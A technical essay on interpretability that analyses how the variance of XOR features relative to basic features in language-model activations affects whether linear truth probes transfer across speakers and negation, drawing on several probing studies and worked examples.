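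R² = 1 − (mean squared distance from activation to prediction) / (mean squared distance from activation to overall average).

An R² of 0.2 means that the feature's value accounts for a fifth of the total variance. Lampinen and colleagues fit the regression on one set of inputs and compute R² on another. They also make their features statistically independent, so that no variance counts towards two features.

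In a balanced two-by-two design, the four cluster averages give the same shares directly. Write x₊₋ for the average activation where a is +1 and b is −1, and so on. Then

u = (x₊₊ + x₊₋ − x₋₊ − x₋₋) / 4

v = (x₊₊ − x₊₋ + x₋₊ − x₋₋) / 4

w = (x₊₊ − x₊₋ − x₋₊ + x₋₋) / 4.

The total variance T is the sum of four parts,

T = |u|² + |v|² + |w|² + S,

where S is the variance within clusters, or the mean squared distance from an activation to the average of its own cluster. The share of a is |u|²/T, the share of b is |v|²/T and the share of the XOR is |w|²/T. The vectors don't have to be perpendicular for this to work. Over a balanced dataset a, b and ab are uncorrelated, so the cross terms average to zero.

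Transfer depends on the ratio |w|²/|u|², which is γ²/α² in the notation of the worked example. The ratio doesn't involve S, but the shares do, and S can be very large for reasons unrelated to a or b. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in Pythia-1.4B, the first principal component accounts for 93–94% of activation variance at layers 3 and 12, but only 11% at the final layer. A feature unrelated to that component could have at most 7% of the variance in the earlier layers, however clearly the model represented it. This makes shares hard to compare across layers, but it doesn't affect the ratio of two shares within a layer. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports the interaction as a fraction of the variance between cluster averages rather than as a fraction of S.

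The measured effect of a also depends on the method. A natural method is to take pairs of inputs that differ only in a and subtract one activation from the other. When b is +1, the average difference is 2(u + w), and when b is −1, it is 2(u − w). The squared length of these differences averages 4(|u|² + |w|²), so the estimate for a includes the XOR's variance. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) uses this identity to separate a's variance from the XOR's before comparing effects in language models.

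### Estimating a small share

A probe can be highly accurate even when the feature it reads takes up little of the variance. Suppose an XOR has 0.1% of the variance in activations with 5,120 entries, and the rest is noise spread evenly over all directions. The noise along any one direction is then about 0.02% of the total, so a probe that had found the XOR direction would be right about 99% of the time. XORs could therefore take up a tiny share of the variance in LLaMA-2-13B, even though probes for them are nearly perfect. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) makes a related point about models of speech, that the speaker's identity could be easier to read than the speech sounds and still account for less of the activations.

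Shares this small are easy to overestimate. Each of the N activations enters the estimate of w with weight 1/N and a plus or minus sign, so the noise never cancels completely. On average,

estimated |w|² = true |w|² + S/N.

The same amount is added to |u|² and |v|², but it makes little difference to them. Suppose that a has 20% of the variance, the XOR has 0.1% and S is about 80%. With 100 inputs, the estimates would average 20.8% and 0.9%, so a would seem to have 23 times the XOR's variance when it really has 200 times as much. With the roughly 3,000 statements in Marks's dataset, the error would be only about 0.03% of the total variance. The bias always inflates the smaller effect by a larger proportion, so when a basic feature has more variance than the XOR, the ratio between them looks smaller than it is.

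Lampinen and colleagues compute R² on fresh inputs, which produces an error in the other direction. Noise in the fitted averages makes the predictions worse and lowers the estimated share by at least S/N, so a feature with no effect gets a slightly negative score.

A third method removes the bias by splitting the inputs into two halves, estimating w separately in each, and taking the dot product of the two estimates. If the noise in the halves is independent, the dot product equals |w|² on average. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on language models. On Marks's data, all the statements about a city would have to go in the same half, because a statement and its negation share whatever the city contributes to the activation.

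### The share depends on the dataset

A feature that is the same throughout a dataset has no variance there, however clearly the model represents it. One commenter on Marks's post gave the example of "this is English", which isn't salient among English texts but is salient in a mixture of English and Spanish. Marks agreed that truth was among the most salient features of his statements about cities, but thought the right comparison was with the full range of text a model processes.

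A few features can take up a large share of the variance when the dataset is narrow. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, ran GPT-2 small on sentences built from 16 names, seven places and seven objects. Fifteen learned features that respond to particular names explained 31% of the variance in the model's activations. Names would explain far less in ordinary text, where most sentences don't contain any.

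How common a feature is has a simple effect. If a fraction p of inputs have the feature, the variance of its ±1 code is 4p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. The interaction of two independent features has the product of their two factors. When both features are equally common, the factors are:

| Inputs with each feature | Factor for a basic feature | Factor for the interaction |
|---|---|---|
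| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.002 |

The interaction shrinks much faster than the basic features do. The effect of a also changes slightly, from u to u + b̄w, where b̄ is the average of b. When b is almost always −1, this is close to u − w, the direction a mean-difference probe learns when b is constant. If u and w are perpendicular, the XOR is largest relative to a when b is balanced, so a balanced experiment like Marks's gives the XOR more weight than natural text would.

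With rare features, a regression on the XOR alone gives the wrong answer. If a and b each hold for 10% of inputs, their XOR is almost the same as "a or b", and the two basic features together predict 78% of its variance. Even if a model had no interaction and u and v were perpendicular, the regression would attribute to the XOR 39% of the variance due to a and 39% of the variance due to b. To avoid this, a researcher has to include a and b in the regression and measure how much the XOR adds. *Beyond Decodability* does the equivalent for speech features by removing each feature from a joint regression and recording how much the error grows.

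### The ranks in LLaMA-2-13B

Marks ran a principal component analysis and found has_not along the first component and has_alice along the third. Their XOR became visible only from about the sixth, and he plotted it on components 7 to 10. This order fits the idea that basic features are more salient.

The ranks don't measure how much more salient the basic features are. If each component had half the variance of the one before, the seventh would have a sixteenth of the variance of the third. If variance were proportional to one over the rank, it would have three sevenths. The XOR would do almost no harm to a probe for has_alice at the first ratio, but at the second it would lower the accuracy of the probe in the worked example by more than ten percentage points.

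Even the variances of the components would give only upper limits on how much variance the features take up. A component's variance includes everything that varies along it, so has_not may account for only part of the first component's variance. An XOR direction confined to the sixth and later components can't have more variance than the sixth, but it could have much less.

One commenter thought the gap in variance looked too small to explain why probes transferred so well, assuming Marks had drawn his plots to the same scale. The commenter added that the plots might be misleading, because the two XOR groups overlapped in them and separating the groups might take further components with less variance.

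The objection is weaker than it looks, because a plot shows distance, and variance is proportional to the square of distance. If two groups are half as far apart in a plot as another two, they have a quarter of the variance between them. In the worked example, the probe still scored 91% when the XOR had a quarter of a's variance, so a difference that looks modest in a plot could be enough.

A more serious limitation is that Marks gave ranks only for has_not, has_alice and their XOR, which are the wrong features to compare. The probe that transferred from Alice's statements to Bob's was a probe for label, so the relevant comparison is between label and has_alice XOR label. For the probe that transferred badly, it is between label and has_not XOR label.

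### The closest measurements in language models

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no published variance shares for two unrelated features and their XOR in a language model. Marks's dataset would be enough to calculate them. Its three features give eight cluster averages, which split into three basic effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction. The ratios for both transfer tests could then be calculated from these effects.

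Houghton and colleagues come closest to measuring this. They took 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk", and split the variance of the activations over those words into the effects of the word, its grammatical class and the interaction between the two. The interaction is what is specific to "walk" as a verb, beyond what it shares with "walk" as a noun and with other verbs. They did the same for 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. In six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the word accounted for 19–38% of the variance, the class for 1–3% and the interaction for 2–8%. The rest depended on the context.

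At first sight this is a counterexample, since the interaction has more variance than one of the basic features. For nouns and verbs it was indeed larger than the class effect, while for subjects and objects the two were similar. But the class effect is one vector, and the interaction has a separate vector for each of the 78 words. An XOR involves only two words. Suppose that the word has 30% of the variance, the class 2% and the interaction 5%, all within the ranges that Houghton and colleagues found. If a researcher picks two of the words at random and uses each equally often as a noun and as a verb, the expected variances, as percentages of the original total, are:

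- the word: 30/2 = 15
- the class: 2 + 5/2 = 4.5
- their XOR: 5/2 = 2.5

The two words' interaction vectors don't cancel when averaged, so half of the interaction goes to the class effect. With only two words, the class therefore has more variance than the XOR on average, whatever the three original shares are. In this example, the XOR has a sixth of the word's variance but more than half of the class's. A word probe would lose little accuracy when the class changed, but a class probe trained on one word could lose a lot when tested on the other.

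These figures can't be used as estimates for Marks's XORs. "Walk" as a verb differs in meaning from "walk" as a noun, so representing the combination is useful to a model. Houghton and colleagues also divided each entry of the activations by its standard deviation, because a few entries with extreme variance would otherwise have dominated. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it makes the ratios different from those in the activations an ordinary probe is trained on.

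In the same paper, Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial language in which 60 word forms and four classes influenced the next word. In some versions the two influences added up (before the final conversion to probabilities), so no combination of form and class had an extra effect. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer still represented a very small interaction. At the widest layer, it accounted for a median of 0.56% of the variance due to form, class and their interaction. It was distinguishable from zero in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. If language models treat arbitrary pairs of features in the same way, their XORs would take up far less than a tenth as much variance as basic features, but that is a large extrapolation from networks with one hidden layer.

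Interactions that a model needs can take up different amounts of variance at different layers. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts that name three months. The model has to work out the interval between the first two and count the same interval from the third. They kept the rest of the prompt fixed and divided the variance of the last token's activations into the effects of single months, interactions between pairs, and the interaction among all three. The share for the interaction between the first two months peaked at layer 15 of 32. The share for the three-way interaction rose sharply around layers 17 and 18, where the model begins to rely on that interaction for the answer.

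Arora and colleagues also found interactions between the other two pairs of months. These had a clear geometric structure, but removing them hardly affected the model's answers, so they more closely resemble Marks's unused XORs. All the shares in this experiment are larger than they would be on varied text, because S is zero when only the months change. The shift between layers suggests that a measurement at one layer, such as Marks's layer 14, may not hold for the rest of the model.

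*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) gives rougher evidence from OpenLLaMA-3B. Claflin approximated the model's activations as sums of learned features, then tried to predict the remaining error from the same features. The predictions reduced the error by 23%, with 95.5% of that reduction coming from weighted sums of features and 4.5% from products of pairs of features. This suggests that interactions have little variance overall, but the learned features may already have captured some of them, and the 4.5% doesn't measure the variance of any particular XOR.

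### A network that learned an easy and a hard feature

The clearest measurement of a gap comes from Lampinen and colleagues, who trained a much smaller network, with four hidden layers, on lists of random binary inputs. Each list had 32 inputs according to the main text and 64 according to the appendix. The network had two outputs, an easy feature and a hard one. The easy feature was the value of a single input, which the main experiments supplied in four copies, slightly widening the gap. The hard feature was the parity of four different inputs, which extends XOR to more than two inputs and means whether an odd number of them were 1. The remaining inputs were noise.

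Tests on new inputs confirmed that the network had learned both features perfectly, and each output was a linear readout of the last hidden layer. Yet *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which restates the results, reports that the easy feature took up over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one around 5%.

The hard feature did not later close the gap. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, but the variance due to that feature kept growing long afterwards, most noticeably while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest.

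A tenfold difference in variance means that the yes and no groups are about three times as far apart for the easy feature as for the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the gap is larger for the easy feature by pushing activations along each feature's direction until the network's answer changed. The hard feature needed a much smaller push.

The experiment also shows that features with less variance appear in later principal components. Lampinen and colleagues could recover the easy feature perfectly from the first two components, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. When they trained networks on more easy features, the hard one appeared in even later components. Marks's XOR may therefore appear late partly because many other features vary in his statements.

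Parity has several possible intermediate steps, so the network might have stored the hard feature in pieces that a regression on parity alone would miss. For example, XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". Lampinen and colleagues tested this with a regression that had a separate label for each of the 16 patterns of the four inputs. This covers every function of those inputs by adding up 15 effects: four of single inputs, six of pairs, four of triples, and the parity itself. A large gap remained when the network learned both features together, but it vanished when the network learned the hard feature first.

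If XORs in language models had a tenth of the variance of basic features, salience would explain most of the successful transfer. But the parity in this experiment differs from Marks's XORs. The network was trained to output the parity, which combined four inputs unrelated to the easy feature. Marks's XORs combine the basic features themselves, and some of these XORs have no known use in the model. One might expect an unused XOR to have even less variance than a required one, and the tiny interactions in Houghton and colleagues' artificial networks suggest this. However, an XOR of two features is simpler than a parity of four, and simpler features tended to have more variance in these networks.

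Lampinen and colleagues also varied how common the features were. Features present in 10% of the data explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, which they attributed to the network learning common features earlier. But part of the difference comes from how variance is defined. The test data had the same frequencies as the training data, and a feature present in 10% of inputs has only 36% of the variance of one present in 50%, if inputs with and without the feature are equally far apart in both cases.

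### Transformers and images

Lampinen and colleagues repeated the measurement in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. The input was a string of letters, and the output was the answers to eight yes-or-no questions about different parts of the string. The simplest questions were whether a part matched a given sequence exactly. Harder ones were whether all but one of the letters matched, which resembles XOR, or whether an odd number of letters matched.

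Just before the output, simpler features again explained more variance. The transformer output its answers one after another, and Lampinen and colleagues measured each feature at the point where it was output, so the features weren't competing for the same activations. Features output earlier also explained more variance. In the last layer of the encoder, the part that processes the string, no feature explained much. More complex features explained less there as well, but features that involved more letters explained more.

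Simpler features didn't always explain more variance. In other transformers, which read strings of nested brackets, the type of the first bracket explained the most variance just before the output. In the encoder, nesting depth explained the most, although finding it requires processing the whole string. With English sentences built from a simple grammar, the identity of a noun explained more variance near the output than whether the noun was singular or plural. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible answers. As with the 78 words, a feature with many values can vary in many directions, so a fair comparison with an XOR needs a basic feature that also has two values.

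The image experiments include a comparison of that kind. Lampinen and colleagues showed image-recognition networks three objects at a time. The networks had to sort one object into one of two groups by colour, by shape and by texture, and to output whether the other two objects were the same or different in each respect. Being the same or different is a relation like XOR, and every question had two possible answers.

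In both architectures tested, the basic features tended to explain more variance than the relations in the layer that pools information across the image. By the last layer before the output, the differences were very small. The tenfold gap in the first experiment was also at the last layer before the output, but in a different network, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the architecture and the task.

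## When is an XOR as prominent as the features it combines?

If salience decides whether a probe transfers, a probe should fail wherever an XOR has about as much variance as the feature the probe was trained to read. Marks's truth probe still worked when the speaker changed from Alice to Bob, but it did badly when the statements changed from plain to negated, so the XOR of truth and negation should be unusually salient.

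### Two directions for truth

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, studied this failure with true and false statements on six topics, such as the locations of cities and the meanings of Spanish words. Each topic has a plain set and a negated set, which adds "not" to the same statements. They coded truth as +1 or −1 and polarity as +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones, and approximated every activation by

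average of its set + truth × G + truth × polarity × P,

where G and P are vectors. G, the general truth direction, points from false to true in both kinds of statement. P, the polarity-sensitive truth direction, points from false to true among plain statements and from true to false among negated ones. The plain and negated sets have separate averages, so the direct effect of "not" drops out.

P is an XOR direction because the product of truth and polarity is +1 when exactly one of "is true" and "contains not" holds, that is, for true plain statements and false negated ones. In the earlier notation, with truth as a and "contains not" as b, G is u and P is −w. For statements about cities, the product is Marks's has_not XOR label, which is whether the city is in the country named.

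Bürger and colleagues measured how well each direction separates true from false using the AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. It is 1 for perfect separation, 0.5 for chance and 0 when every false statement scores higher than every true one. At layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, on topics not used to fit the directions, G had an AUROC close to 1 on both plain and negated statements. P had an AUROC close to 1 on plain statements and close to 0 on negated ones, so this XOR direction separates true from false almost perfectly within each kind.

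It is also prominent. Bürger and colleagues subtracted each set's average activation, averaged the activations for true and false statements separately within each set, and ran a principal component analysis on the results. The first two components accounted for more than 60% of the variance. The first was almost parallel to G and the second to P, with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97. Averaging removes most of the variance unrelated to truth, so the same two components accounted for only about 10% of the variance in the unprocessed activations. These ranks are therefore not comparable with those Marks reported for the XOR of "Alice" and "not", which came from unprocessed activations.

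The same pattern appeared in five other models, including the chat version of LLaMA-2-13B at layer 14, where Marks had probed the base model. So the strong XOR appears in nearly the same place as the failed transfer. A probe trained on plain statements learns roughly G + P, but among negated statements truth moves the activation along G − P. By the transfer formula, such a probe does no better than chance when G and P are about equally long. Bürger and colleagues also attribute the failure to the probe mixing the two directions.

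### The balance changes from layer to layer

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the measurement at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At each layer, they also trained a probe on plain city statements and tested it on the negated ones, so we can compare the transfer formula with results at several ratios of variance.

| Layers | Truth-related variance along G | Along P | Formula predicts for negated statements | Result |
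|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 | wrong order | AUROC near 0 throughout layers 4–10 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | chance | falls between reversal and recovery |
| Middle layers | larger | shrinking | right order | good transfer |

The formula also predicts the size of the reversal. If the AUROC is written as Φ(z), then for a mean-difference probe with equal noise in every direction, changing b multiplies z by (α² − γ²)/(α² + γ²), regardless of the noise level. At layer 7 the multiplier is −0.28/0.48, or −0.58. If the probe scores 0.999 on plain statements (z = 3.09), it should score Φ(−1.80), or about 0.04, on negated ones. The measured value was close to zero.

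Part of this agreement is guaranteed, however, because G + P and G − P point in broadly opposite directions exactly when P is longer than G. The XOR therefore has more variance than truth exactly when truth has the opposite effect in negated statements, and a mean-difference probe has to fail in that case. Logistic regression, which Poulis and colleagues used, was not guaranteed to follow the variances, since it can respond to the noise as well as to the averages, but in this model it did.

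Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, but the probes more likely detect whether the city is in the country named, before the model has combined that with the "not". A probe that detected only polarity couldn't tell true plain statements from false ones, and these probes did so almost perfectly from layer 4. By the middle layers the model has combined the city's location with the "not", and truth is stronger.

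One result from Bürger and colleagues doesn't quite fit this reading. True and false number comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", separate along G but not along P. If P represented whether a sentence is true once any "not" is removed, these comparisons should separate along P too, since they contain no "not". Bürger and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't classify every statement as plain or negated.

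The choice of layer may have made the failures look more general than they are. Bürger and colleagues chose the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. Each of their topic sets has a single polarity, so P contributes to that distance as much as G does. The criterion can therefore favour a layer with a strong XOR, where a probe trained on plain statements transfers worst. Marks might have seen better transfer to negated statements a few layers later.

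*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tests whether transfer to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe, using Llama-2 models and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. According to Poulis and colleagues, it found strong generalization across simple logical transformations. But it used only one layer per model, so apparent differences between models may partly be differences between layers.

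A strong XOR should not harm a probe if b varies in the training data, and the results of Bürger and colleagues support that too. They trained logistic regression on equal numbers of plain and negated statements from all but one topic, and it correctly classified 94.6% of the statements from the remaining topic. A mean-difference probe reached 92.2%, and their own method, which uses G and then adjusts the threshold for polarity, reached 93.9%. These results are from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, where P is strong enough to spoil a probe trained only on plain statements.

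### Correctness as an XOR

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method behind Marks's dispute with Shah, depends on an XOR by design. For example, a pair of texts might contain the same film review, followed by "positive" in one and "negative" in the other. Let s be +1 if the review is positive and −1 if it is negative, and let t be +1 if the answer word is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative". The text is correct when s and t agree, so correctness is the product st. Neither s nor t alone gives any information about whether the text is correct.

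Write p₊ for the probability that the probe gives to the text ending in "positive", and p₋ for the other. CCS adds up the following loss over all pairs and minimises the total:

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term penalises inconsistency and the second penalises low confidence. A probe for correctness assigns 1 to one text and 0 to the other, so both terms are zero.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss can also be zero for a probe based on any other yes/no property h of the question. The probe gives the "positive" text the value of h and the "negative" text the opposite value. With h coded as +1 or −1, that probe computes th, which is again an interaction with the answer word. If h is the same for every question, the probe detects only the answer word, which the normalisation step removes. Every other probe with zero loss computes an XOR or its opposite.

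They proved a stronger result for a corrected version of the loss. (The original is slightly biased towards low probabilities, so a probe that outputs the same probability for every text does best at 0.4 rather than 0.5.) If you reverse any probe's answers to both texts in each pair, for any set of questions, the corrected loss stays exactly the same. It therefore doesn't favour correctness over an arbitrary property. The theorems don't establish which of these probes a linear classifier can express or which one training will find. That depends on which interactions are present in the activations, how large they are, and the starting weights.

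### Distractors that compete with correctness

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in several experiments, with 50 random starts for each method. In the "banana" and "shed" experiment, which used Chinchilla on film reviews, the methods picked out the random word rather than the sentiment.

This order didn't hold for every task and model. When Chinchilla had to choose between two topics for a text, the first principal component separated the texts by the correct choice and the second by which random word they contained, "banana" or "shed". PCA and k-means, a method that sorts activations into two clusters, predicted the correct answer well, while CCS sometimes found one feature and sometimes the other. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, was also less affected by the random words. With the related T5-11B, every unsupervised method performed at chance on the topic task,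 although logistic regression could solve it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the correct answer was present in the activations but not salient enough to find without labels.

In a more realistic experiment, the prompt said that Alice was an expert on the sentiment of reviews and that everyone copied her answers. Each review was followed at random by "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the sentiment poorly. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but T5-FLAN-XXL required about five. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe would give the same results if it only detected whether the word attributed to Alice matched the answer word, so it may not represent an opinion. Under both interpretations, the probe detects the XOR of Alice's stated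 opinion and the answer word, or the negation of that XOR.

Another experiment involved an interaction of three features. In the prompt's examples, Alice chose the right topic for a text unless the topic was a company, in which case she chose a wrong one. The prompt explained that she was an anti-capitalist. Half of the test texts were about companies. Let t be +1 if the prompt ends with Alice giving choice 1, c be +1 if choice 1 is correct, and k be +1 if the text is not about a company, with each −1 otherwise. Correctness is then tc, and "this is what Alice would say" is tck.

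In Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's answer on the company texts, while accuracy on the other texts stayed fairly high. When Alice's examples were all correct, the probes were accurate on companies too. PCA and k-means stayed accurate under both prompts, so the three-way interaction probably had less variance than correctness, even though CCS could find it. The two T5 models didn't show the effect.

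Small changes in a prompt's wording can also affect how well the methods work. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the methods did poorly with an ordinary prompt. They did better, especially PCA and k-means, after an instruction to take each question literally and avoid popular myths. With this instruction, true and false answers also formed clearer clusters in Chinchilla's activations, while the differences in the other models were less systematic. Poulis and colleagues similarly found that asking a model to judge correctness changes its truth directions and can help probes generalize on factual questions.

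### Useful XORs

Shah concluded that some XORs, such as truth in CCS, are better thought of as basic features, because a model has a good reason to compute them. On this view, the definition of "basic" can't exclude all XORs, and a model would give useful XORs high salience and other XORs low salience.

The company experiment partly supports him. The three features were the same under both prompts, but CCS found their combination only under the prompt that gave the model a reason to combine them. The experiment measured the probes' predictions, not the interaction's variance, so the change in salience is an inference.

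The "banana" experiment is harder to reconcile with this view. Whether "positive" comes before "banana" has no known use, yet that XOR beat one that determines whether the answer is right. This may be because Farquhar and colleagues took the activation over the last token, which in this experiment belongs to the random word. By then the model has already processed the answer, so correctness may matter less for predicting what comes next than it did at the answer itself. Usefulness would then depend on the token position as well as the feature.

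More direct evidence that models use some XORs comes from *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026). It gave Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini an assumption such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and a claim such as "John visited PlaceA", then asked whether the claim must be true, must be false, or can't be determined. If both sentences describe the same event, the claim is true when both or neither are negated and false when exactly one is, so the answer is an XOR of the two polarities. If the events differ, the polarities don't affect the answer.

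Both models behaved as this rule predicts. With three assumptions in the prompt, adding or removing "not" in the relevant one changed Qwen3-8B's preference between true and false 37 times as much as doing so in an irrelevant one. To find which parts of an activation were responsible, Doan and colleagues learned a set of 64 directions, replaced the activation's values along them with values from another prompt, and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. For the XOR, changing either polarity alone had to reverse the answer, and changing both had to leave it the same. A set of directions that carries only one polarity would fail this test.

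Doan and colleagues report directions that pass such tests for the XOR as well as for the single polarities. How well the XOR directions carry over to other prompts depends on whether the events match, which also determines whether the XOR matters. They acknowledge that intervening on learned directions can't establish that they have found a unique variable inside the model. A successful replacement also doesn't measure how much variance the XOR has.

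### The risk of circularity

If we define basic features as the ones with the most variance, then "basic features have more variance than XORs" is true by definition and can't be tested. Probes would still rely more on high-variance directions, because that follows from how they work, but calling those directions "basic" would add nothing. The definition would also only restate in terms of variance, without explaining, the fact that probes for truth generalize across speakers but, at some layers, not across polarity.

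A basic feature can't be defined as one that isn't an XOR, because if c is the XOR of a and b, then each of the three is the XOR of the other two. For example, truth is the XOR of "the city is in the country named" and "contains not", but "the city is in the country named" is also the XOR of truth and "contains not". In Llama-3.1-8B, the most prominent of these three features in the early layers is not the most prominent in the later layers, so a feature could count as basic at one layer and as an XOR at another.

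One could call a feature basic if it takes fewer steps to work out from the text, which would at least make the definition independent of variance. This gives the expected answer for "Alice" and "not", because each depends on a single word and their XOR depends on both. It also fits the early layers in the truth experiments, because checking where a city is takes fewer steps than checking that and then applying a "not". But it gives the wrong answer for the later layers, where truth has more variance.

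Usefulness might explain both, provided that researchers judge it before they measure salience. Shah himself said that it is hard to know what helps a model predict the next token. If a researcher finds a salient XOR and then thinks of a use for it, the explanation is circular again. Researchers could avoid this in a version of the company experiment by predicting the interaction's variance under both prompts before measuring it.

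The most promising definition is causal, and counts a feature as basic at a given layer if the model's later computation depends on it. Researchers can test this by intervening on the feature, as Doan and colleagues did. By this definition, the XOR of two polarities would be basic, but the interactions between months would not, since Arora and colleagues removed them with hardly any effect. Replacing a feature's value moves the activation by the distance between the feature's two groups. That distance is larger for a feature with more variance, which may make the feature seem more important than it is. It is safer to remove the feature altogether and measure how much the model's performance drops.

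Under this definition, the variance account is falsifiable, and one case contradicts it. Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on an easy and a hard feature. The network needed both to produce its outputs, so both count as basic, but the hard feature had only about a tenth of the easy one's variance.

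## What happens to a probe when salience is changed?

Comparing features and layers can't show whether variance determines how well a probe transfers or is only correlated with something else that does. A researcher could test this by changing the variance of an XOR while keeping everything else in the activations the same. The variance account makes definite predictions about the result.

### Stretching the XOR direction

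There are two ways to make an XOR more salient. One is to move the clusters apart by adding a vector proportional to ab to every activation. This strengthens the signal but not the noise, so every type of probe can read the XOR more easily. The other is to multiply each activation's coordinate along the XOR direction by a factor c, which stretches the noise along with the signal. Dividing that coordinate by c would undo the change, so the activations contain the same information as before. If transfer still changes, the probe must be sensitive to scale.

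In the worked example from earlier, a mean-difference probe trained on stretched activations with b constant has the following accuracy once b changes:

Φ( (α² − c²γ²) / (σ√(α² + c⁴γ²)) ).

With α = 1, γ² = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, this gives:

| Factor c | XOR's signal variance relative to a's | Mean-difference, b as in training | Mean-difference, b changed | LDA, b changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 98% | 97% | 96% |
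| 1 | 0.1 | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 96% | 77% | 96% |
| 3.16 | 1 | 89% | 50% | 96% |
| 10 | 10 | 76% | 28% | 96% |

Amplifying the XOR by a factor c lowers the mean-difference probe's transfer accuracy, and once the XOR's signal is larger than the basic feature's, the probe is wrong more often than right. Its accuracy stays above 26% however large c becomes, because the probe ends up depending only on the XOR, and amplification increases the XOR's noise along with its signal. The LDA probe's predictions are the same at every c, since it weights each signal relative to that signal's noise.

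Stretching a noisy direction also lowers accuracy on new inputs where b has not changed (third column). In a real experiment, a fall in transfer is therefore evidence for the account only if it exceeds that loss.

Logistic regression should respond to c when there are fewer examples than dimensions, but hardly at all when there are many examples and the classes overlap. PCA should switch abruptly. On balanced data, its first component would change from a to the XOR at a factor of about 1.9, provided that b varies less than either. This happens before the two signals are equal because the variance PCA measures includes noise.

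Shrinking the XOR raises transfer by at most two percentage points here, because transfer is already good. It should help much more with a truth probe trained on plain statements and tested on negated ones. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues found almost four times as much truth-related variance along the XOR direction as along the general truth direction. If the two directions are perpendicular, multiplying the XOR coordinate by 0.51 would make the variances equal, and multiplying it by 0.25 should make a probe that ranked negated statements backwards rank them correctly.

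### Equalising the variances

Whitening rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction. This should harm probes that rely on a basic feature's greater variance, but not affect LDA.

Suppose we whiten the activations in the worked example using data where a and b both vary. The total variance (signal plus noise) is 1.25 along a and 0.35 along the XOR. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives a signal variance of 0.8 for a and 0.29 for the XOR, which raises the XOR's signal variance from 10% of a's to 36%. When b changes, a mean-difference probe trained with b constant then has an average score of 0.8 − 0.29 = 0.51, with a noise standard deviation of 0.60. Its accuracy is Φ(0.85), or about 80%, compared with 96% before whitening. The LDA probe still gets 96%, and a ridge probe falls between the two, depending on its penalty.

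Whitening does more damage when there is less noise. With σ = 0.1, the original probe is almost perfect when b changes, but whitening reduces accuracy to about 60%. At this noise level, the signals for a and the XOR make up nearly all the variance along their directions, so whitening makes them nearly equal. Where the XOR starts out stronger than a, whitening should help by bringing reversed transfer closer to chance.

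The result also depends on which data the researcher uses for whitening. If b is constant in that data, as it is in the probe's training set, whitening turns the mean-difference probe into the LDA probe. That changes nothing in this example, because the noise is equal in both directions, but it would cut transfer from 96% to 5% in the earlier example of an XOR with very little noise. Dividing each entry of the activation by its standard deviation, as researchers often do before probing, does not replace whitening, because a feature spread over many entries can keep most of its advantage.

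Whitening can also prevent a network from generalizing, a problem unrelated to XORs. *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) proves that if a network's first layer is fully connected and that layer's starting weights favour no direction, the network learns from its inputs only through their dot products with one another. If there are no more inputs than dimensions, whitening makes all the inputs perpendicular, so training on some of them gives the network no information about the rest.

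Wadia and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They whitened some copies using only the training images and others using all the images. When they used all the images and had fewer images than dimensions, both linear models and small networks did no better than chance on new images. Performance improved only gradually as they added data. The small networks still had a 20% performance gap between whitened and unwhitened data at the largest size, which had about ten images per dimension.

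The linear models resembled probes, since their inputs were the 512 outputs of an untrained network. They learned faster on whitened data, but their best accuracy on new images was always lower.

The most obvious test of the variance account, whitening all the activations together, would not work on Marks's data. He had about 3,000 statements and 5,120 dimensions, so a probe trained by gradient descent on the whitened activations would perform at roughly chance even on new statements by the same speaker. A researcher would have to reduce the number of dimensions first, or rescale only the directions in question.

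Stopping training early can also make a least-squares probe favour salient features, even when a fully trained one would not. With more examples than dimensions, least squares has a single best solution, and whitening doesn't change its predictions. But gradient descent approaches that solution faster along principal components with higher variance. Starting from zero, the weight on a component with variance λ reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of its final value by time t. At t = 1, the weight has reached 71% of its final value for a component with variance 1.25, and 30% for one with variance 0.35. After whitening, the figure is 63% for every component.

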